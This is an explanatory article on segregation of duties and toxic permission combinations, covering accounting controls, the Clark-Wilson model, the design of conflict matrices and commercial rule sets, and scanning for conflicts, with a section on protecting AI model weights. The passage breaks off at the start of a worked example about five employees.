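# Segregation of duties and toxic permission combinations, from financial controls to AI model weights

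## What segregation of duties is and what it is for

Segregation of duties (SoD) means dividing a sensitive task among people so that none of them can complete it alone. Accountants and auditors use it to protect money and goods, and security staff use it to protect computer systems. Many of them call it "separation of duty" or "separation of duties".

A clerk in accounts payable, the office that pays an organisation's suppliers, may also be able to add suppliers to the accounting system. The clerk can then enter a company that does not exist, give it a personal bank account, and pay its invoices. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, calls this a "fictitious vendor" scheme. In a less noticeable variant, the clerk keeps a real supplier's name and changes only the address or bank account. If a colleague controls the supplier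 list instead, paying an invented supplier takes both of them.

The same split catches honest mistakes. A colleague who compares an account number with the supplier's paperwork is more likely to notice a typing error than the person who made it.

### Duties, permissions and toxic combinations

A duty is a step in a process, such as approving a payment, whatever computer system people use to carry it out. A permission is a right in a computer system to do one kind of thing to one kind of object, such as creating a supplier record or releasing a payment. Software vendors also call this an "entitlement". Assigning permissions one by one is tedious, so administrators group them into named sets called roles. Anyone who receives a role receives every permission in it.

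A toxic combination is a set of permissions that lets one person do what should require two or more. "Create supplier" and "release payment" form one, although each is harmless by itself. If *P(u)* is the set of all permissions that person *u* holds, across every role and system, and *T* is a toxic combination, then *u* violates segregation of duties whenever *T* ⊆ *P(u)*. An employee who changes jobs and keeps an old role can end up with a toxic combination that nobody decided to grant. Because such conflicts can span several systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to consider all their systems together when they set policy.

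SoD does not rule out collusion, in which two or more people agree to defeat a control that assumes they act independently. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets internal control standards for federal agencies, acknowledges in the 2025 edition of its *Federal Internal Control Standards* that segregation makes it harder for managers to override controls but cannot fully prevent it, because employees may act together. SoD does force a would-be thief to find a partner, and the colleague he approaches may report him. A later section reviews the evidence on how much protection this provides in practice.

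### The four duties that accountants keep apart

Accountants usually sort the steps of a transaction into four duties. Authorising means approving the transaction. Custody means holding the asset, such as cash, cheques or stock. Recording means entering the transaction in the accounts. Reconciling means comparing the accounts with independent evidence, such as a bank statement or a stock count, and investigating any difference.

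The number of duties to separate varies slightly. GAO lists four in one passage (authorising, processing and recording, reviewing, and handling assets) and three in another (authority, custody and accounting). The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015) sets the more basic aim that no one person should control all parts of a financial transaction.

Four duties make six pairs. Most of the examples below come from the Office of the Washington State Auditor.

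| Duties in one person's hands | What that person could do or hide |
| --- | --- |
| Authorising and custody | Order goods for the office and take them home, or approve withdrawals from a stockroom and keep the stock |
| Authorising and recording | Enter a payment that nobody owes, then approve it |
| Authorising and reconciling | Approve an improper transfer, then pass over it when checking the bank statement |
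| Custody and recording | Pocket a customer's payment and reduce the debt on the customer's account, so that nobody chases it |
| Custody and reconciling | Take stock and report a full count |
| Recording and reconciling | Enter a false payment and mark it as correct when the bank statement arrives |

Theft from an employer usually involves taking something and keeping others from noticing. When one person holds two duties, some pairs mainly help with the taking and others with the hiding. Most of the value of reconciliation, the fourth duty, comes from the independence of the person doing it. Someone who has never handled the asset has no theft of his own to hide and can report a missing deposit without incriminating himself.

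The pairs in the table are not equally dangerous, because whether two duties conflict depends partly on what else the person can access. In the Washington guide's model of a well-divided office, one employee takes in customers' cash and carries it to the bank. A second keeps the accounting records, a third checks that each day's deposit arrived on time and complete, and a fourth signs cheques and moves money between accounts. The second employee also reconciles the bank account, which combines the last pair of duties in the table. This is tolerable because she has no access to the customers' money. For a clerk who processes payments to suppliers, the same guide treats reconciling the bank account as a conflict, since it makes unauthorised payments easier to make and to conceal. This dependence on other access is a reason to define a toxic combination as a set of permissions of any size, of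 which the pair is only the most common case.

The Office of the Washington State Auditor strongly advises against ever giving one person certain combinations of duties. A clerk who processes payments to suppliers should not also authorise, generate, or audit them, and whoever looks after an inventory should not count it. The office expects some local governments to fall short on most of the other separations, because an office with fewer than ten or twenty employees may not have enough people. Such an office can use a mitigating control, which is a check that managers accept when they cannot remove a conflict, such as a later review of transactions by an outsider. The second edition of its guidance, issued in March 2026, adds more roles to separate and more mitigating controls to choose from.

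### Least privilege and the two-person rule

Two neighbouring ideas often pass for segregation of duties, and NIST gives each its own entry in the catalogue.

Least privilege gives each person no more access than the job needs, but that doesn't always prevent a clerk from inventing a supplier and paying it. In a small office, adding suppliers and paying them may both be part of the clerk's job, and the clerk may use both permissions every day. An auditor who tested only for least privilege would find nothing wrong. Conversely, an employee who moves from payroll to purchasing and can still read old payslips has more access than she needs, but probably not a toxic combination. An administrator applying least privilege takes the job as given and trims the access to fit it. Segregation of duties applies earlier, when a manager decides which duties one job may contain, and it can deny a person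 a permission that he would have used honestly.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in one act, such as signing a cheque or opening a safe-deposit box that needs both the bank's key and the customer's. The two people may hold exactly the same permission, as two cheque signatories do, so a search for toxic combinations would find nothing. The protection comes entirely from the mechanism that refuses a single signature. If nobody operates that mechanism, the rule gives no protection. The Office of the Washington State Auditor recommends two signatures in several places, but warns that some banks do not check for the second. SoD, by contrast, gives different duties to different people, who may do their parts days apart and never speak.

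An organisation can use all three controls on one process. A payments clerk might see only the payment screens (least privilege), be unable to add a supplier (SoD), and need a colleague's approval for transfers above a set amount (a two-person rule). Each control can fail while the others hold, so anyone assessing one has to know which of the three it is meant to be.

### Clark and Wilson on integrity

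In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented the paper "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies". The standard for secure computing at the time was the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems. Military policy was mostly about keeping secrets from people without the clearance to read them. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually worry first about the integrity of their data. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, summarises their argument as a rule that no user, even an authorised one, should be able to change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounts. They concluded that businesses needed some mechanisms that the Orange Book did not supply.

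Segregation of duties is needed largely because authorised users can misuse their access. Controls that keep outsiders out of a payment system do not stop an accounts payable clerk from misusing it, because the clerk is supposed to have access.

Clark and Wilson proposed two main mechanisms. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important data only through programs that someone has inspected and found to leave the data in a valid state. The model is double-entry bookkeeping, where every entry in one account has a balancing entry in another, and either both are recorded or neither is. The second is separation of duty, which splits an operation into parts and assigns each to a different person. In their purchasing example, one person requests the purchase, a second issues the order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorises the payment.

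Well-formed transactions keep the records consistent with each other, and separation of duty is meant to keep them consistent with what actually happened. Both are needed because the records of an invented purchase can balance, with goods received and money paid, even though the goods never arrived. The person at the loading bay can catch this, provided someone else placed the order.

Thirty-eight researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants met that October to test the model, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published the results in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In their summary, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann add a third mechanism, a log of every transaction, so that auditors can later establish who did what. They also report that the dispute with supporters of the Orange Book eased during the meeting. Participants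 came to see the Orange Book as dealing mainly with the operating system, and the new model with the applications that run on it.

The model works through a list. Each entry has the form

(user, TPᵢ, (CDIₐ, CDI_b, …))

where TP, a "transformation procedure", is one of the inspected programs, and each CDI, a "constrained data item", is a piece of data that the program may change on that user's behalf. The computer refuses any action that is not on the list. What it cannot do is judge whether the list is a good one. If an administrator gives one user both the program that adds suppliers and the program that pays them, the computer will faithfully enforce that. So Clark and Wilson required a person to certify that the list keeps duties apart, and they barred anyone who certifies a program from running it. For a similar reason, the programmer who writes an application must not use it on the organisation's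 live data. Parker and Neumann observe that certifying is generally much harder than enforcing, and that the model tries to leave as little as possible to certification. But it cannot get rid of it, and somebody still has to decide which duties conflict.

### What the standards require today

Current standards leave that decision to each organisation. NIST's control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separate people, and to define system access to match. (NIST's August 2025 changes to the catalogue did not affect AC-5.) ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has one sentence on the subject, which AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.3* reproduces: "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." An organisation may even exclude the ISO control if it records a justification, according to The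 Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 5.3*.

NIST's one concrete example is that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. This applies the accountants' concern about concealment to computing. A person who can grant himself access and then edit the access log can hide what he did, much as a stock-keeper who counts his own shelves can hide a theft.

### From false records to stolen files

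Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, may be the most valuable file on a computer system. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Stealing weights doesn't falsify any record, so Clark and Wilson would class it as a disclosure problem, which they treated as the military's concern. They used separation of duty to protect integrity, so it is reasonable to question whether it suits the protection of weights.

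SoD arguably applies here too, because sending a file out of a protected system involves steps much like those of a payment. Someone requests the transfer, someone approves it, someone has access to the storage, the system records what left, and someone compares that record with the approvals. One person who can read the file, open a route out and alter the log can take the file and hide the theft, as the clerk could with the invented supplier. If those permissions are divided among different people, a thief needs a partner or a technical break-in.

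The analogy is weaker for custody and reconciliation. Taking cash from a till leaves a shortfall that a count will show, but someone who can read a file can often copy it and leave the original in place. Counting the files won't detect the copy, so whoever reconciles has to rely on records of what people and programs did. Log integrity therefore matters more than it does in a stockroom.

An organisation can sometimes reverse a false payment, and GAO expects federal managers to design ways of recovering overpayments, but nobody can recall a copied file. NIST notes that an organisation can directly protect information only while it remains inside the system. After that, protection depends on the recipient's controls, and a thief has no reason to have any. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, because they are generally the most cost-efficient and work well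 against fraud and improper payments. It also notes that a detective control is only as effective as the correction that follows is prompt. Detecting a theft of weights may identify the culprit or lead the developer to close the route before a second theft, but it does not bring back the first copy. Later review is therefore a much poorer substitute for segregation here than in a small accounts office, where reviewing transactions afterwards is often acceptable.

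## Writing the rules that say which permissions conflict

Software can find the people who hold a toxic combination only after somebody has written down which combinations are toxic, usually in two documents. The conflict matrix is a table that marks which pairs of duties one person must not hold. The rule set translates those pairs into the permissions of each computer system, so that software can check who holds them. The matrix comes first because managers can read and debate it, which few people can do with a rule set of several thousand lines, and because one wrong cell in the matrix becomes dozens of wrong lines in the rule set.

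### Choosing a process and listing its duties

It is best to start with one process, not the whole organisation. Ferroni (2016), in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, an article for the IT auditors' association ISACA, calls it impractical and meaningless to check everyone in a complex enterprise against every activity. Two duties normally conflict only when they concern the same asset, so the analyst can limit the search to particular assets and the processes that change them. Ferroni admits that the analyst may then miss a conflict by treating one asset as two.

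Buying and paying is a convenient example because nearly every organisation does it. The process has six duties: maintain the list of suppliers, raise an order, approve the order, receive the goods, enter the supplier's invoice, and release the payment. With *n* duties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so six duties make 15. The matrix needs only a triangle of cells, because the order of the duties in a pair doesn't matter and no duty conflicts with itself.

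A real process description will have far more than six steps, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Twenty steps make 190 pairs, and forty make 780. Ferroni (2022), in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, therefore merges steps in which the same person does the same kind of thing to the same asset. For example, drafting a purchasing plan and submitting it to the board become one row, because a second row would reveal no new conflict.

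In the project behind his earlier article, Ferroni had also tried keeping every step and labelling the harmless conflicts as "formal". For example, a payments clerk who checks the details of a request before paying it is, on paper, both verifying and handling money, but that check is part of what makes the segregation work. Merging the steps first worked better because process owners could follow the smaller matrices, though it did not remove every formal conflict and can oversimplify.

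### Testing the fifteen pairs

For each pair of duties, the analyst asks what one person holding both could take, and whether that person could hide the theft from colleagues. The answers depend on the firm's other controls. For example, a firm might require approval for every order and pay for goods only when the invoice agrees with an approved order and a record of delivery, which accountants call a three-way match. This check doesn't cover bills for services such as cleaning or legal advice, which arrive without an order.

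The ratings below are for that firm. A pair of duties is high-risk if honest colleagues doing their ordinary work would probably not stop the fraud, and medium-risk if one of them has a fair chance of stopping it. It is low-risk if the second duty adds little to what the holder could do with the first alone.

| Duties in one person's hands | What that person could do | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain suppliers, raise order | Add a relative's company and order from it at a high price; the approver may query it | Medium |
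| Maintain suppliers, approve order | Add her own company and approve orders from it, if a colleague raises them | Medium |
| Maintain suppliers, receive goods | Sign for goods that an invented supplier never sent; somebody else must first order them | Low |
| Maintain suppliers, enter invoice | Invent a cleaning company and bill the firm; the bill looks ordinary to whoever pays it | High |
| Maintain suppliers, release payment | Put her own bank account on a real supplier's record, pay a genuine invoice, and change the account back | High |
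| Raise order, approve order | Order things for herself | High |
| Raise order, receive goods | Order plausible supplies and take them home from the loading bay | High |
| Raise order, enter invoice | Agree an inflated price with a supplier and enter an invoice to match; the approver may query the price | Medium |
| Raise order, release payment | Pay a favoured supplier early; three colleagues still handle the purchase in between | Low |
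| Approve order, receive goods | Sign for a short delivery and share the difference with the supplier; whoever needs the goods may miss them | Medium |
| Approve order, enter invoice | Enter an invoice for more than the order and approve the difference; the payer may notice | Medium |
| Approve order, release payment | Give both sign-offs on a wasteful purchase, though others order and receive it | Low |
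| Receive goods, enter invoice | Record a delivery that never came and enter the bill for it, supplying two of the three matching documents | High |
| Receive goods, release payment | Record a false delivery and pay for it; the invoice clerk handles the bill in between | Medium |
| Enter invoice, release payment | Enter a false bill from a supplier who is in on the scheme, and pay it | High |

The same results make a compact matrix:

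| | Raise order | Approve order | Receive goods | Enter invoice | Release payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain suppliers | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Raise order | | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Approve order | | | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Receive goods | | | | High | Medium |
| Enter invoice | | | | | High |

Five of the six high-risk pairs are also standard examples in business software documentation. The business software company SAP pairs supplier records with payment runs. SAP PRESS's *Rulesets in SAP Access Control* pairs ordering with receiving, and changing supplier records with posting invoices. Okta, which sells software for managing who can log in to what, pairs creating a purchase order with approving it, and its overview page, *Separation of duties*, pairs creating invoices with paying them.

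Microsoft's example, on the other hand, is receiving goods and paying the supplier, a pair the table rates as only medium risk because an invoice clerk works between the two steps. In a firm where a scanner reads and enters invoices automatically, no person would handle the invoice between them, and the pair would be high-risk.

The matrix also shows how many people the process needs. If the firm separates all twelve high- and medium-risk pairs, it needs at least four. One can maintain suppliers and receive goods, a second can raise orders and release payments, a third can approve orders, and a fourth can enter invoices. Separating only the six high-risk pairs lowers the minimum to three, but one person may then maintain suppliers, approve orders and receive goods. She could add her own company as a supplier, approve whatever a colleague orders from it, and sign for deliveries that never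 arrive. No two of her duties form a high-risk pair, so a matrix of pairs does not reveal the risk of one person holding all three.

### Shortcuts from the theory of duties

Ferroni's 2022 guide replaces most of this case-by-case questioning with a formula. The analyst labels each activity as authorisation, recording, custody or verification, and a spreadsheet marks a possible conflict wherever two labels differ. The method is quick and can find unexpected conflicts. In Ferroni's purchasing example, it marks a conflict within the purchasing department, which both approves request forms and writes the orders. Ferroni accepts that overlap because forms and orders are different assets. But he notices that nobody else sees an order before it goes to the supplier, and suggests that the person who made the request should sign the order first.

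However, the formula misses an important conflict in the example. Maintaining suppliers and entering invoices are both most naturally labelled as recording, so the spreadsheet would leave their cell blank, even though someone with both permissions could bill the firm from an invented company. The formula is useful for a first pass, but somebody still has to consider what a person could do with each combination of permissions.

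The labels themselves are also in dispute. Kobelsky (2014), in *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties*, found significant differences between the theoretical literature, the textbooks and auditing standards, and what organisations do. He proposed separating three groups of tasks:

- custody of the asset, decisions about it and its valuation, and recording;
- primary authorisation and reconciliation, together with the records of each;
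- secondary authorisation, which includes checking the record of primary authorisations and authorising the reconciliation.

Custody and recording are in the same group here, but the usual four-duty scheme separates them. A storekeeper could therefore record the goods he receives, as long as someone else authorises and reconciles.

Kobelsky also distinguishes primary segregation, which lets people detect errors, from secondary segregation, which keeps the control working consistently over time. He built his model from earlier writing, not from a trial, and presents it as an opportunity to improve controls or make them cheaper. It is most useful to a firm that cannot afford to separate all duties, because it suggests which separation to give up first.

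### Rating the risk and naming an owner

A rule recorded only as a cross in a table cell is of little use two years later, when nobody remembers the reason for it. The rule form in Microsoft's business software, Dynamics 365, has fields for the severity of the conflict, a description of the risk, and the action that mitigates it, such as a monthly review by a manager. SAP's software also records a control objective and an owner. One financial company interviewed for *A Framework for Managing Separation of Duty Policies* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2024) attaches to each rule the legal text behind it and the reason for the separation.

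Groll and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners at six organisations with between 300 and 33,000 employees. They found that the knowledge needed to write a rule was spread across three groups. Compliance and risk staff know the regulations but not the software. The people who run a system know exactly what each permission does, but not how it interacts with other departments. The identity and access management team, which administers accounts, understands the technical structure but cannot always judge what it means for the business.

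So no single group can own every part of the rules. In the buying example, the head of finance might own the conflict between supplier records and payments, and the administrator of the accounting system might own the list of permissions that let someone perform each duty. An interviewee at an insurance company described writing rules as politically sensitive because it depends heavily on support from the departments concerned. This is plausible, since each new rule may take away access that somebody uses every day.

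### From duties to permissions

Software can't check a duty such as "maintain suppliers" directly, so each duty has to be translated into a list of permissions. Suppose the firm's accounting system has four permissions for maintaining a supplier: create a record, edit a record, import a file of records, and approve a change the supplier made through a website. It also has five for releasing a payment: run the weekly payments, make a single transfer, make an urgent transfer, print a cheque, and upload a file to the bank. It is dangerous for one person to hold any of the first four with any of the other five, so one cell of the matrix becomes 4 × 5 = 20 permission pairs.

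If the other duties have three permissions for raising orders, two for approving them, two for receiving goods and four for entering invoices, the 12 conflicts expand to 130 pairs. The analyst should not maintain these pairs by hand, because a program can generate them from the 20 permissions, each filed under a duty, and the 12 marked cells.

A case from Groll and colleagues shows how large the saving can be. A banking company with about 4,500 employees sorted its permissions into 14 "SoD classes", which are roughly duties, and marked 32 pairs of them as conflicting. Only 274 of its 7,972 permissions belonged to a class that could conflict. The researchers wrote a program that passed these classes on to the roles containing the permissions, then listed every pair of roles that nobody should hold together, which produced 12,295 rules. The company's staff had only 529 items to maintain instead,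 counting classes, conflicts, permissions and roles. The company's experts said that working with classes took less effort and caused fewer errors, though the researchers did not measure either.

### How commercial rule sets are built

SAP's access control product defines its rules in four layers. According to SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a risk contains functions, a function contains actions, and permissions limit what the user may do with each action. A function corresponds to a duty, and an action is usually a transaction code, a short code that opens one screen or program. For example, opening the user-administration screen SU01 is a risk only if the user also has one of certain activity codes, as SAP PRESS explains. The analysis reports a conflict when a person can perform at least one action from every function in the risk.

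The layers can easily fail to match, even in SAP's own teaching material. Its example risk is that a user can maintain supplier records and start payment runs, but it calls the second function "Process Vendor Invoices". Entering an invoice and paying it are different duties in the matrix above. If a company put only invoice screens in that function, the rule would have the right title but miss anyone who can edit suppliers and release payments.

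The software then multiplies out the actions. SAP gives the case of a risk with three functions, containing 21, 46 and 34 actions, in a company that runs three versions of SAP. The result is 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules, all from one risk. An older release could not process it. SAP's *Rule Generation*, the documentation for that release, uses the same risk to illustrate an error message, because the ceiling was about 46,656 rules per risk. The ceiling is now 1,679,615. (These numbers are close to 36³ and 36⁴, which suggests that the software labels each rule with three, and now four, letters or digits.)

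Counting risks is therefore a more informative way to measure a rule set than counting rules. According to the security company SailPoint's *Managing Rulebooks*, the sets it ships for SAP systems cover more than 240 segregation risks, plus 8 for single permissions that are sensitive by themselves. Its competitor Saviynt counts over 200 risks in *AAG Risk Ruleset for SAP ECC*, in areas from payroll to plant maintenance. Most of SailPoint's customers end up with between 50 and 500 rules in a rulebook, and the company advises anyone who needs more than 500 to get expert help. The twelve conflicts in buying and paying would be a small part of such a set.

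Microsoft's engine is much simpler. A rule in Dynamics 365 names two duties and has no further layers. Microsoft uses "duty" to mean a bundle of permissions inside the software, which may not match a step in the business process. 365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth* argues that rules at this level leave gaps, and that the analysis should go down to the individual screens and objects that a user can reach. An administrator creates such a gap by giving someone a permission directly, outside any duty.

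### One-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many rules

An Okta rule consists of two lists of permissions. The simplest rule is one-to-one, with "create purchase order" in one list and "approve purchase order" in the other. In a one-to-many rule, one permission conflicts with each of several others. A many-to-many rule has several permissions in both lists, and the software reports anyone who holds at least one from each list. The supplier-and-payment conflict suits a many-to-many rule because a single rule, with four permissions in the first list and five in the second, covers all 20 pairs.

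Many-to-many rules save work, but they are correct only if every permission in one list is dangerous in combination with every permission in the other. Okta's example puts "Process Payments" and "Generate Financial Reports" in one list, and "Approve Payment Batches" and "Modify Vendor Information" in the other. Processing payments clearly conflicts with both permissions in the second list. It is much less clear what harm someone could do by generating financial reports and updating a vendor's address, but the rule flags that combination too. Each list should contain only different ways of performing the same duty.

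An Okta rule can also require a user to have every item on a list, instead of any one. *Understand separation of duties conflicts* describes a rule with the group Deal desk on one side and both Finance and Legal on the other. A member of all three has a conflict, while a member of only Deal desk and Finance does not. Such a rule can express some conflicts among three duties, such as ordering, invoicing and paying. A rule on any two of the duties would report everyone that a rule on all three reports, so the three-duty rule gives fewer false alarms, but it misses anyone who does harm with just two.

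Two lists are awkward for expressing a conflict among three duties when each duty can be done in several ways. The first list can include all three ordering permissions, any one of which is enough to match, but the second must specify one invoicing permission and one payment permission, and both are required. With four invoicing permissions and five payment permissions, that takes 20 rules. SAP's format takes one rule because it accepts any action from each of three functions.

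The academic definition is more general than any of these. Groll and colleagues write a rule as

sod({*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, *k*)

meaning that no group of fewer than *k* people may hold all *n* permissions between them. Setting *k* = 2 gives the ordinary toxic combination, and *k* = 3 would require at least three people. Enforcing such rules is computationally expensive. In the six organisations they studied, every direct exclusion was between two roles or two permissions, because staff found pairs easier to understand and manage. A firm that follows this practice has to look for dangerous trios separately.

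### Harmless permissions that add up to a stronger one

The toxic combinations described so far all consist of two or more duties that different people should hold. In another kind, which has little to do with business duties, two permissions that are each harmless alone let their holder obtain a third that nobody gave her.

A well-known example of conflicting permissions comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. A virtual machine on AWS can run under a role, and the programs on it receive that role's permissions. One permission lets a user start a machine, and another lets her choose which role to attach to it. Neither gives her a role's access on its own, because she needs a machine with the role attached. With both, she can start a machine under a powerful role, log in to it, and do whatever the role allows. An administrator can prevent this by limiting which roles she may attach.

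An ordinary rule set will miss this unless it accounts for the permissions people can obtain as well as those they hold. The notation *D* → *q* means that anyone who holds all the permissions in the set *D* can obtain permission *q*. *P(u)* is the set of permissions that person *u* holds. Adding every *q* whose *D* is already in the set, and repeating until nothing new appears, gives *P\*(u)*. The test for a toxic combination *T* then becomes *T* ⊆ *P\*(u)* instead of *T* ⊆ *P(u)*.

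In the buying example, suppose a payments clerk can start a machine and attach to it the role used by the program that imports supplier records every night. She has no supplier permission of her own, so she passes the original test. The extended test adds the program's permission to create suppliers to hers and finds the conflict.

Permission to administer accounts is a similar case, although here one permission may be enough to create the risk. The rule in Okta's one-to-many example flags anyone who can administer user accounts and also, say, modify financial data. But in many systems an account administrator can give herself the second permission, or reset the password of a colleague who has it, so she is dangerous even before the rule flags her. SAP's format has a separate type of risk, the critical action, for access that is dangerous on its own. Account administration belongs in that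 category as well as in the pairs.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a reported conflict that the user could not exploit, usually because the rule is coarser than the access it tests. SAP PRESS describes a user who can post supplier invoices for company 1000 and change supplier records for company 2000. A rule that checks only transaction codes reports a conflict, although she cannot do both for the same company. SAP's remedy is organisational rules, which also compare company codes. They slow down the analysis, so most customers use them only for selected risks. Oracle's business software has a similar condition that limits a conflict to the same business unit.

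Read-only access is another frequent cause of false positives. Oracle's *Eliminate False Positives* describes a permission whose name suggests the user can manage employment terms, but which allows only viewing when granted through a particular role. The same page also mentions functions that a company has switched off and screens where it has hidden the bank account details. Standard rule sets also flag read-only access. An SAP support note describes a customer who objected that three of the risks SAP had shipped included a screen that only displays data.

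Excluding read-only access everywhere would be a mistake, however. Groll and colleagues point out that read permissions can matter for segregation. If the asset is a secret file, such as an AI model's weights, someone who can read it may need little else to steal it.

If one rule flags half a department, or reviewers keep dismissing its reports for the same reason, the rule probably needs changing. In *Segregation of Duties Analysis*, the business software company IFS tells users to check whether the rule is valid in its context and whether it covers too large an area before asking whether the person has too much access. Splitting an oversized area often helps more than adding an exception for each person.

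Each exclusion also assumes something about how the system is set up. If someone later makes the hidden bank details visible again, the exclusion will hide a real conflict. The company-code exclusion is safe only if a change to a supplier in company 2000 cannot affect payments by company 1000. If the two companies share a supplier's bank details, the user in SAP PRESS's example does have a toxic combination, and the exclusion hides it. Ferroni warned about this error when he discussed drawing boundaries between assets.

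### Misses

A missed conflict is worse than a false alarm because it produces no report for anyone to question. Missed conflicts often come from programs a company has written for itself. If the company adds its own screen for urgent payments, payment release has six permissions, but a vendor's rule set covers only five. The rule set therefore misses ten toxic pairs, because the new screen conflicts with the four permissions for maintaining suppliers, the two for receiving goods and the four for entering invoices. SailPoint says customers may add custom transaction codes to its rulebooks, but leaves that work to them.

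In the scheme that Groll and colleagues propose, every permission starts in a neutral class, which can never conflict with anything, until somebody assigns it to another class. This suits permissions such as access to the office Wi-Fi, but it gives the same label to a permission that an expert has judged harmless and to one that came with a new system and that nobody has reviewed. At the bank, 7,698 of the 7,972 permissions were neutral, and the label alone cannot show how many of them anyone had reviewed. A separate "not yet reviewed" label would fix this with little effort, and would produce a list of permissions to review after each new installation.

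Errors in a rule's logic also cause missed conflicts. The SAP support note *Access Risk Analysis returns no results for a specific risk* describes a risk that produced no reports even though users held the conflicting access, while other risks worked normally. SAP files the note under terms that include permission logic and function definition. One plausible mistake of this kind is requiring every permission in a function when any one of them would be enough.

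Sometimes a rule is correct but not yet in use. SAP's software ignores a new or edited risk until somebody generates its rules again. Microsoft warns that Dynamics 365 does not check existing users when an administrator saves a new rule. If a rule has never reported anyone, the firm may have no users with that conflict, or the rule may not work. The analyst can find out by giving a test account one permission from each side of the rule and checking that the software reports it.

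Conflicts are also easy to miss when they span two applications. If a firm keeps supplier records in its accounting system and releases payments on the bank's website, neither system contains both halves of the conflict. The rule has to cover both systems, and the software has to link each person's accounts across them. Functions in SAP's product have a setting for whether they can be part of a cross-system risk. Oracle's *Revised Models in Content Library* lists ready-made cross-system rules, including one that pairs full control of the account-reconciliation product with creating invoices in the main business system. Okta's rules apply only to applications on which the customer has switched on Okta's governance engine, so they miss conflicts involving a bank website outside that group.

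### Rule sets that go stale

Rules also become wrong when nobody updates them. The company installs a new payroll system, merges two departments, or falls under a new regulation, and the rules still test the old arrangement. Groll and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing rules regularly and withdrawing those that no longer apply. A rule set that nobody owns is easy to recognise, because nobody can explain a given rule, some of the permissions it lists no longer exist, and it was last changed before the newest system was installed.

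Buying updates does not solve this by itself. Protiviti (2021), a consulting firm, describes an Oracle update that added eight models, Oracle's word for rules of this kind, and revised three groups of permissions that several existing models used. But a customer's working controls do not change when Oracle revises a model. Oracle's *New and Revised Models in Content Library* explains that the customer has to import the new version and review it. If nobody is responsible for doing that, the company pays for updates but keeps testing with the old rules.

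### Buying a rule set or writing one

Some organisations buy software that can check for conflicting permissions, then find that it has no rules defining which permissions conflict. Microsoft's older product, Dynamics AX 2012, came with sample roles but no segregation rules set up. Dynamics Communities' *Segregation of Duties Reporting in Dynamics Finance & Operations* says that the current product can identify incompatible access but cannot determine which combinations are an unacceptable risk for a particular business.

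The main reasons to buy rules are speed and compliance. Groll and colleagues call a purchased set the "safe bet" from a regulatory point of view, because an auditing firm or similar supplier has confirmed that it met the requirements when it was sold. But a purchased set usually covers only one application, may be expensive, and is not available for software the company wrote itself. It contains little explanation, because the supplier expects the customer to enforce the rules, not maintain them. The customer never learns enough to change the rules, and so depends on further purchases.

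Writing the rules builds that knowledge, but it takes time from people who have other jobs. Five of the six organisations that Groll and colleagues studied used classes like those at the bank, typically 15 to 50 of them, and the researchers recommend this approach. Their evidence is useful but limited, because the sample is small and two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells identity-management software. The bank whose data they used to test the framework was also one of the organisations they had derived it from.

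Companies rarely rely entirely on purchased rules or entirely on their own. An engineering company in the study bought a standard set of rules for its main business system, while a telecommunications company combined purchased rules with its own. SAP describes the rule set it ships as a template.

The two documents suggest buying part of the rule set and writing the rest. The transaction codes that can change a supplier record in SAP are largely the same at every company that uses SAP, and the vendor knows them better than its customers do, so that part is worth buying. Whether the person who receives goods may also release payments depends on who enters the invoices and how many people work in the office, which no vendor knows. The organisation should write its own matrix, use it to decide which risks in the purchased set to switch on, and add the permissions for its custom programs and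 any system the purchased set leaves out.

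## Finding the people who hold conflicting permissions

Once a firm has a rule set, a computer can test one person against it almost instantly. Most of the effort goes into working out what each person can do, because permissions sit in several systems, under different account names, and inside roles that include other roles.

### The scan, step by step

A scan for toxic combinations has four steps:

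1. Join each person's accounts. Export the accounts from every system that the rules cover and match each one to a person, preferably by employee number. Keep a separate list of accounts that match nobody.
2. Expand roles into effective permissions. Take each person's roles, add any roles that those include, and collect all their permissions. Then add permissions granted directly, and any that the person could obtain by using the ones already collected. The result is the set *P\*(u)* from the previous section.
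3. Test each rule. For every person *u* and every toxic combination *T*, record a hit if *T* ⊆ *P\*(u)*.
4. Report the grants that caused each hit. For each permission in *T*, list every account, role and direct grant that gives it to the person. If she has a permission through two roles and an administrator removes only one, the conflict remains.

The exports should come from the systems where people work, not from the archive of approved requests, because administrators can often create accounts without a request. The *ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* from the US Department of War (DoW, 2026), formerly the Department of Defense, requires a continuous comparison between the access the department has authorised and the access that exists in each system. The comparison should find dormant accounts, grants made outside the official process, and manually created administrator accounts.

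The department also does the first step on a very large scale. DoD's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* describes a single record for each user that combines their relevant data under one account. The department uses these access records, among other things, to audit who can use which applications, according to *DoD E ICAM PIA*, a privacy assessment from its IT agency, DISA.

### Five people and six permissions

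Suppose a firm releases payments on its bank's website and does everything else in its accounting system. It tests the six high-risk pairs from the buying and paying matrix. Five employees have these roles:

| Person | Accounting system | Bank's website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Supplier clerk | Payer |
| Ben | Invoice clerk | |
| Chloe | Purchasing manager, which includes the Buyer role | |
| Dev | Storekeeper, and Invoice clerk from his previous job | |
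| Ella | Buyer | Payer |

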